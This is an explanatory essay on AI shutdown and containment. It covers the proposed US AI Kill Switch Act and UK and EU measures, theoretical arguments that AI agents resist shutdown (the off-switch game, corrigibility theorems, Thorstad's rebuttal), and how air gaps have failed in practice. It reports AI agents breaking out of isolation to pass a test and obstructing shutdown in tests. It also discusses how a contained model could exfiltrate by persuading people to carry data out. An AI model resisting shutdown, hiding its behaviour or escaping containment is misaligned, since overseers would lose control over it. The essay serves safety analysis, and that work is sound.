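The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would legally require some companies to be able to stop their AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover a system if developing it takes more than $100 million worth of computing power, the company offers it to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

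The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. A company would have 15 days to report what the bill calls a covered incident. Four kinds of event would qualify:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least 100 million dollars in economic damage
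- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

Once the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, tell users as far as practical, and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

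Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to 20 million dollars a day, compared with 2 million for other violations. A company near the bill's revenue threshold earns about 1.4 million dollars a day from its system, so the larger fine would hurt it. But a company earning more than about 7.3 billion dollars a year from a system would lose more by switching it off than by paying the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take such a company to court.

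The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion makes sense because developers need to be able to test whether a model would sabotage a shutdown without triggering a federal emergency each time it does. But it may also cover the incident that helped to prompt the bill. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal OpenAI test and involved a model the company had not released (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). OpenAI's critics might reply that an agent inside another company's live systems is no longer part of a test. Even then, the bill might still not apply, because it covers only systems that a company offers to others.

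The bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Two related House bills followed in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidance on controlling agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the other, the AI Emergency Button Act.

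### Britain's refusal and Europe's stop button

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones and the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding emergency powers to a cyber-security bill. Sobel's amendment, which the campaign group ControlAI backed, would allow regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they use, in an AI emergency (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Clement-Jones called such a power a "vital safety net" (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

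The British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". A spokesperson argued that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that an emergency block on access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

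This is a strong objection to blocking a foreign model but a weaker one to Sobel's amendment, which also covered data centres. A minister who closed a data centre in Slough could stop an agent running there, but not a system running in Virginia. The power would have been narrow, but perhaps useful against the kind of moderately dangerous agent that Colgan and colleagues imagine.

The government later sought other powers over AI companies. According to an opinion article critical of the change, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it proposed its own amendment to the same bill in October. The amendment would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies and require tests of their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Inspection might help officials notice a danger earlier, but it would not by itself stop a system that was already causing harm.

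Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, because it could keep them from stopping the system when they should.

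Article 14 applies to individual products. If a bank presses the stop button on its credit-scoring system, it stops scoring loans, but the underlying model may keep serving thousands of other customers. The requirement for a *safe* state is still useful, because a system that controls machinery or a power network can do damage by stopping halfway through a task. Operators will also be more willing to press the button if they know what happens next.

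### Would a legal duty help?

American law does not currently require the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working off switch. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act want to settle the shutdown procedure in advance. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu writes. He complains that officials now have no graduated options between doing nothing and a shutdown that people would feel around the world. The June suspension of Anthropic's models supports his argument, since the government had to use export law, which was not designed for that purpose.

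The bill's supporters also say it would be good for business. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to a car's brakes and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers from those who cannot. If he is right, developers have a reason to build switches without a legal duty. The better argument for such a duty is the gap between private and public costs. A law can make every rival pay for a switch, and a government order can take the decision away from the company that would lose money by stopping. But a company that obeys still loses customers, so it has a reason to contest the order.

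Opponents worry that the switch itself could be dangerous. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) puts the most extreme form of this objection in its headline. A more modest form is hard to dismiss. Any mechanism that can stop an important system on command is a target for hijacking, and an official could also misuse it or act on a false alarm. If hospitals and banks rely on the same model, a mistaken order would stop their work too. The House bill partly addresses this concern. It would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure and whether services could move to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

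Colgan and colleagues instead criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Under the House bill, for example, the department could send an order to the developer of their imagined hacking agent, but the developer has no control over the agent. The medium-sized firm that runs the agent would probably earn too little from it for the bill to apply, and the bill gives the department no power to order the data centre to act.

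## Why a system might avoid being switched off

A shutdown order can still fail if the AI system has interfered beforehand, but the system would need a reason to do so. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, sees no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts unless people build them in.

Russell quotes this remark and replies that a machine will avoid shutdown even without such an instinct, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. Staying on is then an instrumental goal, one that matters only as a step towards some other goal.

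### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). By "drives" he meant tendencies that an advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, is a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play any more games once it is switched off, so shutdown scores very badly by its own measure. Omohundro concluded that it would resist being unplugged and try to copy itself to other machines. Russell's version involves a robot sent to fetch coffee. He writes, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," which the philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes in *The shutdown problem* (2024).

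In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding the logic. It is simple, but it depends on four premises:

1. The system predicts the results of its actions and picks the ones that best serve a goal.
2. Shutdown would leave that goal less fully achieved.
3. The system can foresee a shutdown and do something to make it less likely.
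4. Nothing else that the system aims at outweighs the benefit of staying on.

Here, words like "goal" and "prefer" describe only how a system acts. A chess program, for example, acts as if rooks were worth more than knights, whether or not it feels anything about them.

The first premise fits some systems better than others. Omohundro argued that systems able to improve themselves would come to fit it, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. This gives a system a reason to remove inconsistencies that waste its resources, but it could keep harmless ones indefinitely.

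The second premise holds for open-ended goals, such as winning as many games as possible, and for unfinished tasks. It fails if the task is done or another machine will finish it. An agent whose copies will continue its work loses little when one instance is shut down, so on this argument it has more reason to make copies than to defend any particular machine.

The third premise doesn't hold for MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. Thornley is fairly confident that MuZero doesn't know people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so. Whether it shuts down therefore depends only on what people want. An agent with a web browser, a command line and some knowledge of the world might know that people could shut it down and be able to prevent them.

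Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. In a 2012 paper quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), Bostrom wrote that even agents with no intrinsic concern for their survival would often care about it "instrumentally to some degree". Other concerns could outweigh such a reason. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent has an incentive to stay switched on, whatever its goals, but accepts that this is "an incentive, not a prediction". Russell goes further, predicting that a superintelligent machine *will* already have taken steps against the switch.

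*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that people might also give an AI a self-preservation goal on purpose, either because they would be happy to see it replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion. A system can defeat containment even if it isn't trying to preserve itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke out of isolation to pass a test.

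### The off-switch game

Omohundro's robots are certain of their goals. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) examines what changes if a robot is trying to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

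Suppose the person knows U, allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait must either act, which is worth E[U] on average, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, so the best it can do is max(E[U], 0). Waiting is never worth less than this, because the person can choose differently in good and bad cases, while the robot has to make one choice for both.

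For example, suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. In the last row of the table, the person makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| The robot's choice | Result if U is +10 | Result if U is −10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs with probability e | 10 × (1 − e) | −10 × e | 6 − 10e |

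Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 4 more than acting because a person who presses the switch reveals that the action would have been harmful. The robot should therefore treat a person differently from a random event such as a lightning strike. A random event that shuts the robot down half the time gives it no information about U, and leaving the outcome to such an event would be worth only 1.

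### When the person makes mistakes

In this example, the robot does better by waiting than by acting only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that acting would be a mistake. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, waiting is better only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. A robot that is 99 per cent sure its action would help therefore has reason to wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

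If a robot is certain that the value of its action, U, is +10, it gets 10 by acting and an expected 10 − 10e by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, where e is the chance that the person wrongly does so. Waiting gains the robot nothing if the person never errs, and lowers its expected payoff if the person might. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that when a robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

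Sometimes a robot would be right not to wait for a human's decision about whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. The danger is that a very capable system might judge its adult operators equally unfit to use the switch, and it might be wrong.

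Unequal stakes can make the robot much more willing to wait. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +10, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −1,000. Acting is worth −0.1 on average, while waiting is worth 9.9 − 19.9e, where e is the probability that the person errs. Waiting remains the best choice until the person errs almost half the time. A robot that takes a small chance of disaster seriously therefore has reason to defer even to a rather unreliable person.

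Later work reached similar conclusions with other versions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved it for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recast it with simple probabilities, much like those above. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a fallible person leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then not always.

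Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want has no basis for choosing which actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and that extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

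Their model covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information about U. They note that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needed from those sources and then decide for itself.

The robot might also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an AI whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has a reason to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the mistake is in the goal, which the AI doesn't doubt.

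### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. As a small test case they took an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a scoring rule, or utility function, that would make the agent behave well around the button. They wanted the rule to meet five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
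- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or get somebody else to press it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when somebody presses the button. Suppose it expects to score 100 points by carrying on. If the reward for shutting down is 20, it gains up to 80 points by keeping people away from the button. If the reward is 150, it scores more if the button is pressed, and might do something alarming so that people press it. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives.

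The agent's prospects change as it works, so the reward for shutting down has to change too. Soares and colleagues examined a rule, adapted from a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, that compensates the agent for whatever it expects to lose by shutting down. The rule works in simple cases but has two flaws.

One problem is that the agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop command, because the rule makes up for any points it would lose if they failed to stop.

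The other flaw is that the agent can gain by having the button pressed after bad luck. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it can expect 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent scores 10, so the rule gives it the same 10 as compensation when the arm presses the button. The agent can now expect 10, so it builds the arm.

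Soares and colleagues found no rule that met all five requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises this result, showing that no single reward function can meet all five across a class of situations in which the agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own rewards. This does not rule out other designs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) returns to uncertainty and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an AI assisting a person.

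### Thornley's first theorem

Thornley shortens the list to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause its being pressed, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He then proves that agents meeting some seemingly ordinary conditions will fail the second requirement.

In his setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. Suppose the probability of a press is 50 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent the press and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. The choice changes only that probability, and the agent gives up nothing by making it.

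In words, the first theorem is that an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers what it expects if somebody presses the button will reliably try to cause it. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
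- It doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. If two courses of events differ only in whether it tried to interfere, it ranks them equally.
- It doesn't care how probability is divided between outcomes that it ranks equally.
- Its preferences are consistent: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a better chance of getting that outcome.

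These conditions imply that the agent will interfere. It would rather keep running, interfering raises its chance of doing so from 50 to 90 per cent, and by the third assumption it has nothing against interfering.

The theorem leaves open whether an agent would have a preference about the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent often would. He imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent either prefers one run or is indifferent in every pair, and its preferences are consistent, it can be indifferent in at most six pairs and must prefer one of the runs in the other 30 or more.

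The third theorem drops the assumption that an agent loses nothing by interfering. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would deprive it of the 101. More patient agents would give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

### Thorstad's reply

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad asks whether any of this supports the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. Supporters of that claim need to show both that agents sometimes resist shutdown and that it is difficult to build competent agents that will stop on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown the second point.

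He first objects to the fourth premise of the instrumental argument. An agent may have several goals, and staying on can help with one while harming another. Suppose a robot gains 10 points by delivering coffee and loses 50 by defying a person who tells it to stop. Staying on would help it deliver the coffee, but it scores higher by stopping. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have. A coffee robot, for example, has nobody to serve if everyone is dead. To predict resistance in such cases, one would have to know the agent's goals and how much weight each has.

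His second objection is that a preference for continuing doesn't settle what an agent will do when somebody asks it to stop. When Thorstad's dog picks up something foul on a walk, it prefers to eat it. But when he tells the dog to drop it, the dog's preference changes and it obeys.

Thorstad thinks a shutdown request could change an AI agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, so an agent that takes it seriously may conclude that shutting down is the better outcome. By Thornley's theorem, the agent will then try to cause the shutdown. The request also means that the agent would be defying somebody if it interfered. An agent that cares about people's wishes would mind that, so Thornley's third assumption would no longer hold.

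Thorstad also criticises a proof by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training. In some new situations there are many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, so most of those sets favour carrying on. Thorstad objects that, by the same assumption, an agent trained not to steal garden snakes would have at best an even chance of leaving an unattended albino snake alone. Modern models generalise to new cases much better than that.

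Thorstad's last objection is that there is too little evidence to support a prediction about catastrophes. He accepts that some leading models have obstructed a shutdown command in tests. But the tasks involved no significant harm, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in the models that a second team examined.

### What defenders can answer

Thornley's earlier paper contains an answer to the point about several goals. Designers can train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button, but they can't currently measure how strong the dislike is. It may be strong enough for every case in training but too weak when the agent could gain much more by interfering. For example, a robot that loses 50 points for defying a person will still defy them if doing so gains it 60.

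The dislike may also be too narrow. An agent trained not to block people's access to a button might still hide its behaviour, mislead them, threaten them or build a version of itself without a button. Thorstad would expect a well-trained agent to see what these actions have in common, as it does with snakes. The disagreement is partly about how well training carries over to unfamiliar situations, which neither paper can settle by argument.

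The dog example is less reassuring if the agent can act before anyone makes a request. In Thorstad's model, the request comes first and the agent then chooses. A real agent might have weeks in which nobody is suspicious. If it would obey a request but do better without one, it has a reason to hide anything that might worry people, much as dogs learn to eat forbidden things out of sight. Thorstad could reply that an agent with real respect for people's wishes wouldn't hide things from them, but that assumes its training instilled such respect.

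A request also changes an agent's mind only if the agent treats people's judgement as evidence about what it should do. When people make a request, the drug-giving AI imagined by Soares and colleagues would learn that they object, but their objection has no bearing on its goal. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects AIs to care so little about people's wishes has to defend that expectation. This is a fair reply to anyone who confidently predicts disaster.

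Defenders can point out that nobody could run the decisive experiment, because it would put humanity at risk. Researchers will always have to reason from milder cases. That is a reason to take the existing tests seriously, but it doesn't make them stronger evidence.

Thorstad's argument is also less help to someone relying on an off switch. He shows that the case for catastrophic resistance has gaps, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows the same for the broader claim that AIs will seek power. But anyone who says that people can *always* switch an AI off needs good reason to think it won't interfere, and gaps in the argument that it will interfere don't provide one. Thorstad's point that a catastrophe would ruin most goals also has less force when the harm is smaller. An agent that extorts money from hospitals can do serious damage without putting its own goal at risk.

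### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Some researchers are trying to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building AIs whose goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had already raised the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem.

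Thornley has explored agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather find five facts than four in two equally long runs, but has no preference between a long run and a short one. It therefore has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in simple grid games, where they collected coins and could press a button to get more moves.

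Thorstad discusses a game in which an agent collects coins on a grid. The game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses it, because the extra moves let it reach both coins. An agent that is neutral about the game's length is as likely to choose the short game as the long one, so it often misses a coin. It would be just as likely to choose the short game if the long one offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss of performance for the sake of safety a "safety tax", and doubts that it is worth accepting unless the danger is better established.

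How much the loss in performance matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If the operator should, they can recover the missing coins by allowing more time, and the agent's neutrality about how long it runs leaves that decision to humans. The loss is harder to avoid when an agent has to look after itself to do its job. For example, a delivery robot with no preference between a short run and a long one has no reason to recharge before its battery runs out halfway along the route.

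## What an air gap is, and how real ones have failed

Operators who can't be sure that an AI system would accept being switched off can also limit what it can reach while it runs. An air gap is the strictest common way to do this. In its glossary, CISA (2020), the US government's cyber-security agency, requires that two air-gapped systems have no physical connection and that data pass between them "only manually, under human control". TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* rules out wireless connections too.

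This definition still allows people to carry data across. Someone who copies a file onto a USB drive and plugs the drive into an isolated computer is using the air gap as its designers intended. Most publicly known air-gap failures involved a drive like that.

### Firewalls, approved lists, sandboxes and data diodes

Suppose a drug company runs an AI model on a computer. Chemists give the model laboratory measurements, and it suggests molecules for them to make. The company wants only measurements to go in and only suggestions to come out.

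A firewall is a device or program that checks network traffic against a set of rules. It usually keeps intruders out by blocking connections that strangers try to open, but it often lets the computers inside connect to almost anywhere, so a program on the chemists' computer could upload whatever it had access to. A list of approved sites is stricter, because the computer can contact only named addresses, such as the one that supplies its software updates. But every request carries some data out, and an approved site may have flaws or pass messages elsewhere.

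The company could instead run the model in a sandbox on a connected machine. If the administrators misconfigure the sandbox or its software has a serious flaw, the model may be able to reach whatever the machine can reach.

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow only one way. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so nothing can travel back along the fibre, whatever the software on either side does. The receiver therefore can't confirm what it got. Ordinary internet software often waits for confirmations, so a diode needs special programs at both ends, and the sending program may transmit each file several times in case part of it goes missing. A diode also doesn't inspect the data, so an infected file can pass through in the permitted direction.

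| Arrangement | What can reach the chemists' computer | What can leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical firewall | Replies to any connection the computer opens | Almost anything, to almost any address |
| List of approved sites | Data from the listed sites | Data sent to the listed sites |
| Sandbox with no network access | Files that the operators put in it | Files that the operators take out of it, unless the software fails |
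| Data diode pointing inwards | Anything sent from outside | Nothing through the diode |
| Data diode pointing outwards | Nothing through the diode | Anything the computer sends |
| Air gap | What a person carries in | What a person carries out |

Companies that sell computer services use the term "air gap" more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists logical and cloud air gaps alongside physical ones, and rates the physical kind as the most secure. A logical gap separates systems with software but leaves the cables in place, so it is closer to a firewall or a sandbox than to an air gap in CISA's sense.

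### Why people cross the gap

Isolated computers still need maintenance. Researchers keep finding flaws in old software, and somebody has to carry the fixes to an air-gapped computer. Without them, the computer accumulates well-known flaws, but keeping it up to date means regularly bringing in files from outside. When a part breaks, the supplier may send a technician with a laptop that was on another customer's network the day before. The replacement part may also contain software that nobody at the company has examined.

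At the drug company, the chemists bring measurements in and take suggestions out on about 250 working days a year, which makes about 500 crossings. Monthly updates and quarterly service visits bring the total to about 516. If each crossing has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting something harmful through, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 40 per cent.

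The chemists may also take shortcuts. Even if the rules require them to scan every drive, a scan takes a few minutes and almost never finds anything, so it is easy to skip when they are in a hurry.

### A flash drive in the Middle East

In 2008 an infected flash drive compromised the US Defense Department's classified networks. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the incident two years later and called it the most significant breach ever of American military computers, according to *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures* (Daniel, 2010). In remarks reproduced by CHDS, an American homeland-security centre, Lynn said somebody in the Middle East had used the drive to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Until then, he said, "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

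The malicious program spread undetected on both kinds of network. Associated Press (2010) quotes Lynn's description of "a digital beachhead" from which data could be sent to servers under foreign control. He did not say in that passage that any secrets had been sent.

Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010) describes the program as a relatively unsophisticated worm, meaning it copies itself from machine to machine. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn told reporters. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency, but Brookings' *Insiders doubt 2008 Pentagon hack was foreign spy attack* reports that some insiders doubted this. If they were right, the case is in one way more worrying, because a worm that wasn't aimed at the Pentagon still got onto its classified networks.

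The department banned flash drives from its computers and later modified the ban, according to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*. Data could still leave on other removable media. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents and passed them to WikiLeaks in 2010. She needed no malware because she already had permission to read the files. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* contrasts the leak with the supposedly stringent response to the infection two years earlier.

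### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged industrial machinery. Many people believe that American and Israeli teams created it to attack the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where fast-spinning machines called centrifuges separate one kind of uranium from another. Small industrial computers called controllers run such machines. Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier* explains that engineers often program them from Windows computers that aren't connected to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. Stuxnet altered the controllers' instructions and hid the changes from anyone who checked.

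How the worm got into the plant is less certain. Symantec, a security company, suggested that the attackers introduced it through a contractor or an insider, who may not have known, and that a removable drive carried it on the last step. Symantec called this speculation. It had firmer evidence about the early spread, because each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had infected along the way. Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one organisation, the same infected drive went into three computers.

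The amount of damage is also uncertain. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* reports that the attack destroyed many centrifuges. Zetter (2011) describes technicians carrying centrifuges out of the plant one by one. But Ralph Langner (2011), an industrial control systems specialist who analysed the worm's code, wrote that he didn't know whether the objects the surveillance cameras showed were damaged centrifuges or "oversize soda cans".

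A security company called VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010, at least a year after its makers first released it. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Encyclopedia.pub attributes the discovery to a programming error that let the worm spread to an engineer's computer at the plant, and then to the internet when the engineer went home. Symantec says instead that the worm spread from the five organisations to others they worked with. Its account is better supported because it draws on the infection records, although these cover only part of the outbreak.

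Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers. They also needed a copy of the plant's equipment to test the worm on, digital certificates stolen from two companies, and four unpatched software flaws. They couldn't count on sending orders to a computer with no internet connection, so they had to build every step of the sabotage into the worm.

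After the Stuxnet attack, many organisations put more emphasis on air gaps. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* treats this as a misunderstanding of the attack. Stuxnet's makers had expected to find isolated computers and designed the worm to reach them.

### Seventeen toolkits, all with USB drives

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 publicly known toolkits that attackers had built over 15 years to get into air-gapped networks. All 17 used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Researchers have shown in the lab that data can also leave a computer as faint physical signals, but ESET found no actual or suspected attack that used such signals.

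Most of the toolkits let attackers work remotely. The attackers infected an internet-connected computer and relied on staff to carry drives between it and the isolated network. Less often, the attackers seem to have had a helper on site. About half the toolkits could only send data out, so the attackers could not send the malware new commands once it was inside.

ESET's list is probably incomplete. Security companies discover much new malware through reports their products send from customers' computers, and an air-gapped computer sends none. Several toolkits operated for years before anyone exposed them, and ESET knew of three only from leaked documents. An attack that used heat or radio might be even harder to notice. ESET also counted only malware that communicates across the gap, which leaves out people like Manning who copy the files themselves. USB drives are the main known route, but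 attackers may have used others that nobody has found.

Later cases also involve removable drives. *GoldenJackal threat group targets air-gapped government systems* (SC Media) reports an attack on isolated machines at two government offices in Europe. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a North Korean group's tools that use removable drives to pass commands and data between connected and air-gapped computers. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the tools but names no isolated network that the group got into, so it is better evidence of the group's intentions than of successful attacks.

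### An unchecked drive in Japan

In February 2025 Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, found malware on a USB drive at a regional headquarters in Itami. Staff had been using the drive since April 2024, including on systems cut off from the internet. One of them had brought it in against the rules, and the headquarters had registered it as equipment during the response to an earthquake. Staff had also not done the virus checks required at every use. The army published these findings on 15 September 2026, as reported in 三村 (2026), *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (in Japanese).

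Accounts differ on how serious the infection was. Cluley (2026), in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*, reports that Nikkei Asia used leaked documents to link the drives to Chinese hacking operations. According to CyberInsider, Nikkei found that the malware matched a strain that an American company had connected to a Chinese hacking group. Japan's defence ministry says the malware is an old type that only copies itself. The ministry found no data theft or spread to other systems, and has not confirmed any link to China.

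Even if the ministry is right, an infected drive was in use for about ten months around systems the army thought it had isolated, and the army still doesn't know where the drive came from. In response, the government ordered a nationwide audit of USB use in local governments, according to Seo's *Japan to Launch Nationwide Audit After Malware-Infested USB Breach in China-Linked Case* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) discusses the danger that insiders pose to India's air-gapped defence networks.

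### What an air gap costs an attacker

Most of the known failures came from routine handling. The Pentagon and the Japanese army had both separated their sensitive networks from the internet, but in both cases someone then connected an infected drive. The Japanese staff skipped a virus check that would have taken a few minutes and might have caught the malware ten months earlier.

Air gaps still make a deliberate attack much harder. ESET attributes all 17 toolkits to advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, patient groups that often work for governments. Seventeen in 15 years is only about one a year. This may be partly because ordinary criminals have little to gain from a military network, but the difficulty must also put many of them off. Malware can cross a gap by accident, as it may have done in Japan, but making it do something useful on the other side takes far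 more planning because the attackers can't easily watch what happens or correct their mistakes.

Alexis Dorais-Joncas, a researcher at ESET, says that an air gap gives extra protection but is "not a silver bullet", because attackers can still exploit outdated systems and poor employee habits.

### When the suspected adversary starts inside

Malware has to get into an air-gapped network before it can do anything, but an AI suspected of being dangerous is already inside because its operators put it there. Checking incoming drives for malware does nothing to contain the AI, so the operators have to concentrate on what leaves the network.

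Being inside also removes one of the attacker's main difficulties. Stuxnet's makers had to plan every step in advance because they couldn't steer the worm once it was in the plant. A capable model could look around, notice that a plan had failed and try another without any contact with the outside. But unlike Manning, it can't walk out with a disc, so it needs people to carry things for it, either unknowingly or because it has persuaded them.

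The air gap protects best against a leak of the model's weights. Suppose the drug company's chemists carry out one megabyte of text a day, which is several hundred pages. At that rate, carrying out a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 2,700 years. But a harmful script or instructions for making a molecule with a hidden danger may take up only a few kilobytes. The company also has to enforce the limit, because a single large portable drive could hold all the weights.

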